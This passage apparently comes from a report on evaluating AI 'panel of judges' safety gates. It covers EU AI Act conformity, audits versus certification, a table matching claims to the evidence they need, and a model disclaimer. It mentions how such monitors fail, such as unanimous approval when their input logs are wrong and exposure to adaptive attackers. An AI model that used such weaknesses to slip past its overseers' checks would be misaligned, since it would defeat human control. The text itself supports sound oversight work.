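Whether the Act treats a panel of models as high-risk depends on where the panel is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so a panel that protects a power grid plausibly qualifies, while the firewall gate at the online shop probably doesn't. The Act lets the provider of a grid panel carry out the required *conformity assessment* itself. Once the high-risk duties apply, the provider could therefore truthfully declare that the panel conforms to the Act, even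 though nobody independent had tested it. The rules are stricter for AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift, if European law already requires an outside body to assess that product.

Auditing an AI company is also different from certifying its product, though people may confuse the two. An auditor who confirms that a company follows its published safety procedures has examined the company's conduct. The audit provides little evidence about how many unsafe actions the gate misses unless the auditor also tested a particular version of the gate for a particular use. A register of approved auditors can show who is qualified to do this work, but an audit by someone on the register doesn't certify the product. A voluntary pledge to use outside auditors is weaker still, since it describes work that the company intends to have done.

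### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The gate missed 0.3% of unsafe actions in our tests." | The number of different unsafe actions, where they came from, the number of repeat runs, the false-alarm rate, how escalations counted, and the exact models and prompts |
| "Our judges have different blind spots." | A count of the unsafe actions that all the judges missed, from a test in which every judge saw the same actions |
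| "It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe actions in our company." | About 3,000 independent unsafe actions that resemble the company's own, with no misses |
| "We have proved a limit on its errors." | The theorem, evidence that each assumption holds in use, and the share of safe actions that the gate blocks |
| "It resists attackers." | Tests by people who know how the gate works and can adapt to it, with a list of what they were allowed to control |
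| "It works in production." | The period and number of actions covered, the incidents recorded, and the method for finding unsafe actions that the gate approved |
| "It meets SIL 2." | A defined protective function and how often it must act, a failure calculation for the whole function, and evidence that the design process and redundancy meet the standard |
| "It conforms to the AI Act." | The category that applies, the completed conformity assessment, and whether the provider or an outside body carried it out |
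| "It is certified." | A certificate that names the issuing body, the standard, the version and the permitted use |

An accurate disclaimer for a prototype with results like He and Yu's might read:

> This gate is a research prototype. In our own tests, it approved an unsafe change in 2 of 600 trials, which covered 120 invented scenarios run five times each. We have not measured how often it misses unsafe changes in real operations or against an attacker who adapts to it. The results apply only to the models, prompts and settings listed here. The judges can unanimously approve a dangerous change, especially if the logs or records they read are wrong. No independent body has assessed or certified the gate. It should not be the only protection against changes that cannot be undone.
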